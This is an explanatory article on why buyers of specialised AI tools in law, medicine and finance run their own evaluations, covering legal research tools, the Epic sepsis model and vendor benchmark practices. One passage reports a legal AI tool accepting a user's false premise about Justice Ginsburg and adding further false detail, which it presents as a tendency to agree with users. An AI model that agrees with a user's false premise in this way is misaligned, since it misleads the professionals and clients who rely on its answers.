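# Why buyers of specialised AI tools run their own evaluations: law, medicine and finance

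## Specialised AI tools, benchmarks and the people who buy them

Specialised AI tools are software built for the work of one profession. Law firms use them to research cases, review contracts and draft documents. Hospitals use them to read scans or write up consultations, and banks use them to screen transactions or summarise filings. Most combine a general AI model with data, search and an interface suited to the profession. The vendor is the company that sells the tool, and the buyer is the organisation that pays for it and is responsible for its use. Vendors publish figures on how well their products work, but many buyers still run their own tests, at some expense.

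Specialised AI tools are now common, at least in law. In Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026), all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology reported using AI made for legal work in 2025. More companies are selling these tools too. In *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, Ambrogi (2026) counted Microsoft as the fourth major AI company in five months to build products for lawyers.

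### What is inside a legal research tool

Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel Legal, a specialised AI tool for lawyers, and also owns Westlaw, one of the two databases that dominate American legal research.

The product is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text. CoCounsel contains several. According to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026), a model called Thomson handles bulk document review by default, models from outside companies handle other work, and a firm's administrators can choose a different model for the review task. Thomson is only partly the vendor's own. Constantin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen*, reported that Thomson Reuters spent $40 million on it and started from Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

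The vendor adds a search of its own database to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps. The system first searches the database for documents relevant to the user's question, then passes the question and documents to the model, which uses both to generate an answer. A model working alone may give a plausible but wrong date for an obscure court decision, because its training text contained little or nothing about the case. With retrieval, the record of the case becomes part of the input.

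The vendor adds instructions and an interface to the model and the search. The instructions, such as to cite a source for each proposition or to keep to one state's law, go to the model with every question. CoCounsel's interface includes an agent that drafts inside Microsoft Word and a review table that, according to Thomson Reuters, takes up to 10,000 documents and 100 questions. For the version that judges use, Thomson Reuters (2026) also advertises linked citations and a check by KeyCite, Westlaw's service for flagging cases that later courts have overturned.

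Each of these parts can raise or lower the quality of an answer, so a model's score does not carry over to the product around it. Retrieval is the clearest example. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, answers were accurate 58–63% of the time when the researchers supplied the right documents, and much less often when the system had to find its own. In another test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, the rival tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, although no such judge ever served. The tool returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the search matched "judge" and "Luther", and wrongly named Wilgarten as the author of an opinion someone else had written.

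A tool's interface can also affect test results. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested survey tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis on yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut much of the context that explained the questions. The LexisNexis tool took the full text, but its answers depended on how many states the user asked about at once. On a sample of 24 questions, 12 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

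Over the whole set, Westlaw's tool scored 58% and LexisNexis's scored 64%. An ordinary retrieval system from an earlier study had scored 66%, and answering yes to every question would score 50%. STARA, a research system that attaches definitions and cross-references to each provision before passing it to the model, scored 83%. Some of the paper's authors helped build STARA, which is a reason for caution about the size of the gap.

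### Benchmarks, hallucinations and abstentions

Those 1,647 unemployment questions form a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a marking method that people use to compare systems. A vendor benchmark is one that a company designs, runs or pays for and that scores its own product. Thomson Reuters (2026) published one in July, a table comparing its Thomson model with models from Google DeepMind and Anthropic on law, tax, accounting, coding and other subjects. The table compares models, but a law firm buys CoCounsel, a product that contains more than the model.

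In a buyer-side evaluation, the buyer runs or commissions a test on tasks it cares about, alone or with other buyers. In a small evaluation, for example, a law firm might take thirty research questions from closed matters, where its partners already know the answers, and put them to a tool it is trialling.

"Hallucination" has no settled definition, and the measured rate depends on which one is used. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support the point. They give the example of an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for cases and statutes that do not exist. The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of about 200 questions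 in 2024 under the wider definition, which is still useful. The rates themselves are out of date because both product lines have since changed.

A tool abstains when it declines to answer or reports that it has no answer. The ideal response about Judge Wilgarten would have been a note that the database held no opinions by anyone of that name. But a tool that abstains too often is useless. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product in the 2024 study, gave either no real answer or no supporting citation on more than 60% of the questions.

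An alignment property describes how a tool behaves rather than how capable it is, such as whether it admits ignorance or corrects a user's mistake. Magesh and colleagues gave Ask Practical Law AI a question that assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the decision, but the tool accepted the premise and added further false information about the case. A more knowledgeable model could fail in the same way if its training or instructions favoured agreement with the user, so a test of legal knowledge alone may miss the problem.

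### Why buyers cannot judge quality by looking

A wrong answer from a language model usually reads as well as a correct one. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) sorts legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them. A free online lookup can show that a cited case does not exist. Checking whether a later court has set a real case aside requires a citator, usually a paid service, which tracks what happened to the case. Somebody has to read the case to find out whether it supports the point. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute will catch a needless concession in a brief.

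The middle kinds can be very hard to see. In one of the 2024 examples, Lexis+ AI stated an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had discarded in 2022. It linked to a real case that no court had overturned, and the citation carried LexisNexis's own positive signal. But the cited passage described an older case, which the Supreme Court had overruled. A lawyer would have to open the link, read the passage and know the later history to notice the error.

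Checking the answers takes expert time, and even researchers don't always have enough. In the unemployment study, Westlaw's survey tool gave 596 yes answers that appeared to be false. Its outputs were long and full of citations, and Afane and colleagues judged a full check impractical. Their answer key also had errors. It came from Department of Labor attorneys, whose teams spend more than six months compiling the state-by-state tables. Of 181 answers in which STARA reported a provision that was not in the key, 135 were right and the attorneys had missed the provision. Correcting these errors raises STARA's score to 92%. The researchers rechecked only STARA's answers in full, so the commercial tools' scores may be somewhat too low.

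Some errors come to light only after a document has left the firm. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, described a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, that a lawyer had revised with generative AI. Opposing counsel told the court that the brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer filed a corrected version that dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. In a hospital or a bank the delay may be longer, since a missed finding on a scan or an unfair refusal of credit can take months to surface, and perhaps nobody will trace it to the software.

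### Who answers for a mistake

Lawyers are responsible for what they file in court, including any errors an AI tool introduces. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Lawyers' ethical rules already required competence, including an awareness of the benefits and risks of the technology they rely on. Some courts have since made this duty explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a change to one state's court rules requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

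Buyers of a professional product remain responsible for the work they do with it. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, reported that outside counsel for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities had appeared across eight court filings. The lawyer responsible had used a legal AI platform, mistakenly believing that it was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. Regulation offers buyers little help. Guha, Zhang and colleagues, in *There is no free benchmark*, observed that emerging rules on legal AI mostly address the people and institutions that use it, and that few apply to the products.

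Hospitals and banks are in much the same position. A hospital owes its patients the same care whether it wrote its software or bought it, though an injured patient may also be able to sue the maker. Bank supervisors expect a bank to manage the risks of a purchased model as its own.

In July 2026, Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) reported over 1,700 legal cases with hallucinated facts, cases or laws. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases, which had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), logged its hundredth suspected or confirmed case in October.

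Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes, with some exceptions, only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so its totals omit errors that nobody caught. The totals also aren't limited to specialised tools. When the count was a little over 400, Afane and colleagues noted that most incidents came from consumer chatbots. The number of new cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, with more than five weeks of that quarter left. He credits better models and tools, and does not regard hallucination as a major problem.

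He may well be right about invented citations, which are the easiest errors to catch. The count is a weaker guide to how often briefs misdescribe real cases. Even a rare error can harm a firm. Bloomberg Law reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prominent firms, had to apologise to a bankruptcy judge for error-ridden documents.

### Legibility, and the choice it leaves

A firm would have less need to test if it could look up how each product performs. Guha and colleagues call a field "legible" when public benchmark results exist for the systems in common use. A field can be legible even if buyers do not know why a model produced a given output or how a company built the model. They could still choose sensibly, much as doctors rely on a drug's trial results because they cannot tell from the molecule's structure whether it works.

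By this standard, law does worse than medicine. One reason is that many legal tasks produce open-ended text that only a trained and well-paid lawyer can grade, and two good lawyers may disagree about whether a brief is persuasive. Legal answers also vary by place and date. Rules on eviction can differ between counties and change from year to year, whereas pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in Palo Alto and in Tuscaloosa. Guha and colleagues add two more differences. Medicine has long measured outcomes, while law tends to measure effort, such as hours spent. Hospitals also have advanced IT departments, while few legal buyers can assess a vendor's figures critically.

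The contrast with medicine is real but easy to exaggerate. Guha and colleagues cite a chest X-ray model for detecting a collapsed lung. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.87 overall but only 0.77 on patients who had not yet received treatment, for whom detection mattered most. A hospital that relied on the published average would have overestimated how well the model worked for those patients. Law has also been catching up in some areas. When Guha and colleagues wrote, no public benchmark covered the drafting of briefs. By November 2026, Hicks could cite one from Harvey, which itself sells legal AI. On that benchmark, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points needlessly or dropped good arguments.

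A buyer who has to decide now can rely on the vendor's claims, which are free and quick to get. But the vendor wants the sale, and even an honest vendor may test the wrong things because confidentiality rules may keep it from seeing how firms use its product. The buyer can instead rely on a third party, such as a university group, but independent researchers often struggle to get access. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues and gave them access to its research tool only after their first results came out. Independent findings also become outdated quickly. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool within about two months of the team's tests.

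The buyer can also run the test itself. It has real work to test the tool on and a subscription that gives it access, but it must find the staff. Dan Surowiec, chief information officer at the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, told Bloomberg Law that the firm's lawyers were eager but adoption was slow because the firm had limited capacity to vet tools, train people and set up governance. A firm that pays for a careful test has little reason to share the results with competitors, so the next buyer starts without them. Many firms now sign one-year contracts to keep their options open, so they face the same decision at each renewal.

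## Why a vendor's score may not hold for the buyer

A vendor's accurate score can still be a poor guide for a particular buyer. Every score depends on the tasks chosen, how they were run and marked, and which version of the product was tested. The buyer may have different work, a stricter definition of error, or an older version. The best-documented disputes of this kind concern a legal research tool and a hospital sepsis alarm. Both vendors defended their figures, and outsiders did not show that either figure was false.

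### The mix of cases

Suppose a legal research tool gets 95% of simple look-ups right and 60% of questions that need several steps of reasoning. The vendor tests it on a set in which 70% of the questions are look-ups. The overall score is the average of the two rates, weighted by how common each kind of question is:

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% = 84.5%

A firm that mostly handles complex disputes might send the tool only 30% look-ups. The same tool then scores:

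0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 70.5%

The tool's error rate at the firm is 29.5%, almost twice the 15.5% implied by the vendor's figure, even though the vendor has hidden nothing and the tool has not changed.

The mix can also change which product looks better. Imagine a rival that is slightly weaker on look-ups and stronger on the hard questions.

| | Look-ups | Multi-step questions | Vendor's mix (70% look-ups) | Firm's mix (30% look-ups) |
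|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 95% | 60% | 84.5% | 70.5% |
| Rival | 90% | 70% | 84.0% | 76.0% |

The first tool wins narrowly in the vendor's test and loses by more than five points at the firm.

If the vendor publishes a score for each kind of question, the firm can recalculate the overall score for its own mix. The vendor's overall score alone is much less useful, even if the vendor discloses its mix. A tool could score 84.5% on the vendor's set by getting 100% on look-ups and 48% on the rest, or 78% on look-ups and 100% on the rest. On the firm's mix, the first tool would score about 64% and the second about 93%.

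### Easy questions and generous procedures

A vendor can also raise a score by choosing easier questions within a task. Guha and colleagues give the example of Paxton AI, a legal AI company that announced more than 94% accuracy on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to classify whether one case treats another favourably or unfavourably, which is a citator's job. This is hard for established citators, and an earlier academic comparison found that they often gave conflicting results and sometimes made "egregious errors".

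According to Guha and colleagues, however, Paxton used a dataset labelled only for whether a case explicitly overruled another. Judges who overrule a case usually say so plainly, so even a very simple program that counts the words in a passage and ignores their order gets nearly everything right on this dataset. A score of 94% is unimpressive by comparison, and it is no evidence that the tool can spot when a court has narrowed an older decision without saying so.

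A score also depends on how many times the tester asks each question and which answer counts, because generative tools often give different answers to the same question. If a tool is right 70% of the time and the tester asks three times, giving credit when any answer is right, the score rises to about 97%, assuming the tool's mistakes are independent. In practice a tool tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The buyer may not benefit from that gain, because a lawyer who asks once has only a 70% chance of getting a right answer, and one who asks three times still has to work out which answer to believe.

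Google reported that its Gemini model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Gemini's score was real, but Google had prompted the model in a non-standard way, so the score wasn't comparable with the one reported for GPT-4. When testers ran both models under the same conditions, GPT-4 came out ahead.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

The tests that Magesh and colleagues ran at Stanford in 2024 remain the clearest example of a vendor and an outside tester getting very different numbers for the same tool. The results are now out of date, since LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have replaced the products tested and law firms have later tests to consult.

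The team wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that nobody could suspect them of keeping only questions the tools got wrong. They pasted each question into the products by hand.

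Lawyers and legal researchers on the team first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and then checked the sources of the correct ones. They defined hallucination broadly, counting any answer that was incorrect or that cited a source that did not support it. They classed refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete, and only correct answers with valid sources as accurate.

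Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions, incomplete on 18% and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42%, incomplete on 25% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it was incomplete on 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its remaining answers were hallucinations. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would have thought Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI equally safe.

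Some of the errors were basic. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court decided. It also reported that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

Part of Westlaw's high hallucination rate may come from the length of its answers. They averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement was enough for the whole answer to count as a hallucination. If each statement had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements would have an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with twenty would have a 33% chance. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Magesh and colleagues traced 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations at least partly to faulty reasoning about the documents it had found,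 compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI.

Before the study, the vendors had made strong claims in loosely used terms. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues observed that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also pass that test. In a press release, a Thomson Reuters executive defined hallucinations as plausible answers that are "completely false". That definition would exclude a mostly correct answer that misdescribed a case, though the Stanford team would count it as a hallucination. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) argued that an irrelevant source that looks authoritative may do more harm than an invented case, because it can mislead a user who trusts the citation.

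### Ten per cent against thirty-three

The first version of the Stanford study left out Westlaw's main AI research tool because the researchers did not have access to it. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a library of how-to guides, checklists and templates. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reports that critics objected to the omission. The criticism was fair, since a firm can learn little about one product from a weak result for a different product with a small library, even if both come from the same company. Once they had access, the researchers put the same questions to the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May, and it did worse than Lexis+ AI.

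Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, replied on a Thomson Reuters blog that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". The company had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreement. Dahn suggested that the Stanford set included kinds of question the company "very rarely or never" saw from customers. The product's home page also warned users that the tool could make mistakes and that they should do further research.

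According to Guha and colleagues, this was the first time Thomson Reuters had published an error rate for the tool. They compared the implied 10% with the study's 33%. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared the 90% with the study's accuracy figure of 42%, which makes the gap look even wider. Neither comparison is quite fair, because Dahn did not explain how the company's graders treated a refusal, a correct answer without a citation, or a good answer with one wrong sentence.

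The choice of questions must account for some of the difference. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions on purpose, both because lawyers most need research help with those and to test the claim that retrieval had solved hallucination. Only the vendors know what lawyers ordinarily ask, and the researchers wrote that their rate was not an unbiased estimate of how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary use.

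A different mix of the four kinds of question probably would not alone explain the gap between the Stanford team's 33% and Thomson Reuters' 10%. In the case-mix example, changing the mix moved the score because the tool was much better at one kind of question than the other. The Stanford team found hallucinations in every category, and the rate for general research questions was only slightly lower than for questions about jurisdiction and recent changes. For the figure to fall to 10%, Thomson Reuters' questions would have to be easier within each category, or its graders more lenient, or both.

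The Stanford team published its questions and marking rules, and a fourth marker who worked only from the written rules agreed with the original marks on 85% of a sample of 48 answers. Thomson Reuters published neither, so nobody outside the company could find the source of its disagreement with the Stanford team, as Guha and colleagues concluded. Two of those colleagues, Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho, had also worked on the Stanford study, so they aren't neutral judges of the dispute, but the point about missing information still holds.

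Both figures could be right. A firm that asked routine questions might have seen an error rate near 10%, and one that used the tool for unsettled law a rate closer to 33%. Dahn encouraged customers to compare the product with its competitors, and wrote that many had done so and chosen Westlaw.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis in time. More than half of American hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The first version, released in 2018, calculated a new score from the patient's record every 15 minutes, and hospitals could set it to alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

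Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested the model on its own past patients. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The study covered 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and about 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers measured 0.63.

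A hospital also needs to know how well the alerts work. The researchers set the threshold at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, and the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 33%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with about 7% if stays had been flagged at random. Staff would therefore have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

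Much of the gap between 0.83 and 0.63 arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined a case of sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but in his view its definition was not the one that matters to a hospital or its patients.

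The first model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by picking up that suspicion, but its alert then comes too late to help. A later University of Michigan study tested for this. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it had only data from before patients with sepsis received treatment or tests.

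Epic disputed the 2021 findings and called the set-up hypothetical, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on, and had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms for ordinary ward staff. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

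Epic's point about the alarms was reasonable, because each hospital has to choose its own balance between missed cases and false alerts. But a different threshold would leave the AUC at 0.63, because the AUC measures how well the model ranks patients across all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would also have lowered the share of cases caught, which was already only a third. The 183 patients were 7% of the sepsis cases, and the model flagged about 38 hospital stays for each of them.

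*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that scores for the first model ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in tests at other hospitals. At least one hospital therefore got the best result Epic had advertised, while in at least one other the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that looked for an explanation in differences between nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. How sick the patients are and how common sepsis is appear to affect the model's performance, so the case-mix problem arises in medicine too.

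### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86, and this time the vendor's figure held up well. The researchers measured 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Georgia and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients.

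When the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarms were still a burden, because only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's could get far too many alerts or far too few. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour when a blood count is missing. The researchers followed that advice, which excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

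The counting method also made a large difference. The figures above treat each hospital visit as one case, and the model succeeds if its score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis sets in. But a nurse receives individual alerts, and may want to know whether the patient is about to become seriously ill. Wong and colleagues also assessed every 15-minute score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours. The AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to handle between 24 and 69 high scores for each correct one. A vendor could truthfully quote either set of figures, but the per-visit figures look much better.

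The new results may also be somewhat inflated. All four sites had retrained the model on their own patients, so the study does not show how it performs without that step. The alerts were live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The rate of sepsis did not rise after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, while more than 100 still had the first. Because both versions share a name, a hospital with the first could read the new results and wrongly conclude that they applied to its own software. Legal tools can change with even less warning. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the answers, especially from Lexis+ AI, changed during their study. They could not tell whether the vendor had changed its own software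 or the underlying model.

### Weak results inside a good average

The chest X-ray model scored 0.87 overall but 0.77 on untreated patients, possibly because it had partly learned to recognise the treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Many of the positive X-rays in the test came from patients who already had a drain, which is visible on the image. Guha and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for a good average that conceals a weak subgroup.

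Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a similar pattern in Epic's second sepsis model. They ran it at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in New England without showing staff the scores, and analysed 198,494 encounters. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

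The large number of healthier patients probably explains most of the difference. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 374 of those 135,163 visits involved sepsis. Most of these patients were easy to rank below someone with sepsis, and each such comparison raised the overall score. Patients ill enough to stay were harder to rank correctly and accounted for most of the sepsis cases, so the lower figure would have been more useful to a hospital concerned mainly with its wards.

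The same study shows how much a model's measured performance can depend on the definition of sepsis alone. Dutta and colleagues compared the model's scores with three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition that most researchers use, 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality rules, and 0.85 under the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track the disease. The number of sepsis cases among the same patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A vendor could accurately quote 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same model.

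### What vendors put in writing

A buyer could correct for many of these problems if the vendor described its test in enough detail. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what vendors disclose when a customer asks. They examined a fact sheet of 23 open-ended questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, gives to companies that want to sell AI to its members. They interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, and analysed 39 completed fact sheets.

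Of the 39, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Other vendors gave an overall score, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", without describing the data behind it. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat them or use them to compare products. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business results, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time needed to write a report, which doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

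Vendors explained what their products were for much better than they described the training data. On a three-point scale, 16 of the 39 fact sheets got the top mark for describing the intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest mark for describing the training data.

The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the completed fact sheets in a searchable registry, and several vendors saw them as a chance to advertise. Vendors also worried that competitors could obtain anything they wrote through public records requests. One vendor was reluctant to describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". Some buyers did not want the detail either. A finance specialist at a city agency cared whether a product solved the problem and had no interest in how it worked.

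These were local governments, and most of the vendors interviewed worked at companies with 50 or fewer staff. A large bank or hospital chain may well get better answers than a small city, because it can sign a confidentiality agreement and demand more. A small law firm probably can't do that. Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies to use the fact sheet to start a conversation, and to rely on audits, pilots or tests of their own to judge a product's quality.

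Even a vendor that wants to be open may not have all the answers. Many of the companies had built their products on models from larger developers and could not see what data had gone into them or how they worked. Some suggested that the form should offer a list of common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

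## Who pays for a test, and how payment can bias it

A careful test of a legal or medical AI tool is expensive, mainly because experts have to mark the answers. Whoever pays for their time usually also decides which tools to test, which tasks to set and who may read the results. A vendor, a hospital and a university would make those choices differently, even if all three wanted an honest answer.

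### What a test costs

Suppose a law firm is choosing between three research tools. It puts 300 questions to each tool, and two lawyers separately mark every answer, spending 15 minutes each per answer. A lawyer's time costs the firm $300 an hour.

300 answers × 2 markers × 15 minutes = 150 hours per tool

3 tools × 150 hours × $300 = $135,000

This leaves out subscriptions, the work of writing the questions and the time spent settling disagreements between the markers.

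The test is worth paying for only if it might change the firm's choice. Suppose the wrong tool would cost the firm $1 million in wasted licences, rework and mistakes, and the test has a 20% chance of preventing that loss. The test is then worth $200,000, which is $65,000 more than its $135,000 cost. The firm would break even at a 13.5% chance, so a firm that is already nearly sure of its choice probably shouldn't pay for the test.

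A ten-lawyer firm could not justify the same test. If the wrong tool would cost it $50,000, a 20% chance of avoiding that loss is worth only $10,000. But twenty such firms could split the bill and pay $6,750 each. A small firm could also run a smaller test. Fifty questions per tool, with one marker, would cost $11,250 for all three tools, though a test that small can reveal only large differences between them.

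These sums depend on the results staying useful for the whole contract. If a vendor replaces its product after two months, as LexisNexis did in 2024, a test can lose much of its value.

### Who can pay, and what each payer wants

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Who sees the results | Bias to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's own staff | The buyer | The buyer | Towards its own kind of work, and the tool its managers already favour |
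| A consortium of buyers | The members, in fees or staff time | The members, and sometimes the public later | Towards the needs of the largest members |
| A tester that the buyer hires | The buyer | The buyer, and others if it agrees | Towards findings that win the next contract |
| A tester that vendors pay | The vendors, and indirectly their customers | The vendor, which may publish only good results | Towards leniency |
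| Researchers with a grant | A charity, university or research funder | Usually everyone | Towards new questions and striking results |
| A public body | Taxpayers, or industry through fees | Usually everyone | Towards tasks that officials know how to measure |

Guha and colleagues compared vendors, purchasers, academics and governance bodies (such as bar associations and government agencies) as possible suppliers of public tests of legal AI. They found that the groups with money and access have conflicts of interest, while the groups that people might trust more lack money or expertise.

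Vendors can afford a good test, but they want to sell the product, so the figures they publish may make it look better than it is. A vendor's private tests may be more reliable than its public ones, because its engineers need accurate figures to improve the product. Guha and colleagues suggest that regulators could make companies disclose those private results.

Law firms tend to keep their results private, because firms that would benefit from the same tool probably do similar work and compete for the same clients. If twenty large firms each ran the $135,000 test without sharing the results, together they would spend $2.7 million on largely the same information.

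A buyer's own staff may not be neutral either. A partner who argued for a tool may score it too generously, and a lawyer who fears being replaced may score it too harshly. A hospital may also depend on its vendor for testing tools. Epic, for example, supplies software for validating models. An outside tester has no office loyalties but wants to be hired again, and a client that has already announced a purchase may not welcome a poor result.

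Some buyers also have a financial interest in the vendor. The venture arm of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, invested in Abridge, whose software drafts notes from doctors' conversations with patients. Kaiser later offered the product to its own doctors. The law firm A&O Shearman has developed AI agents with Harvey, partly to sell them to other firms. Buyers like these know the product unusually well, but a bad test result would hurt their investment.

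A consortium avoids duplicated costs, but its members are rarely the same size. If a firm with 1,000 lawyers joins nineteen firms with ten lawyers each, and they divide the $135,000 by headcount, the large firm pays about $113,000 and each small firm about $1,100. The small firms get the test cheaply, but the large firm will expect to choose most of the tasks.

Guha and colleagues expect tests funded by a consortium of law firms to favour the high-volume transactional work of big firms over the needs of solo practitioners and public interest groups. The consortium would also tend to test only the tools its members already use, which would shut out newer products. Large firms might even form a separate consortium and leave the rest with a poorer one. If a consortium publishes its findings, firms that didn't pay can read them too, so members may insist on keeping them secret for a time.

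Academics usually have no product to sell or client to protect. However, journals often require them to publish their questions, and vendors can then train on those questions, deliberately or by accident. Journals also prefer new tests to repeated ones, although buyers need tests to be repeated because the products keep changing. This preference for novelty may also make a surprising failure easier to publish than confirmation that a tool works.

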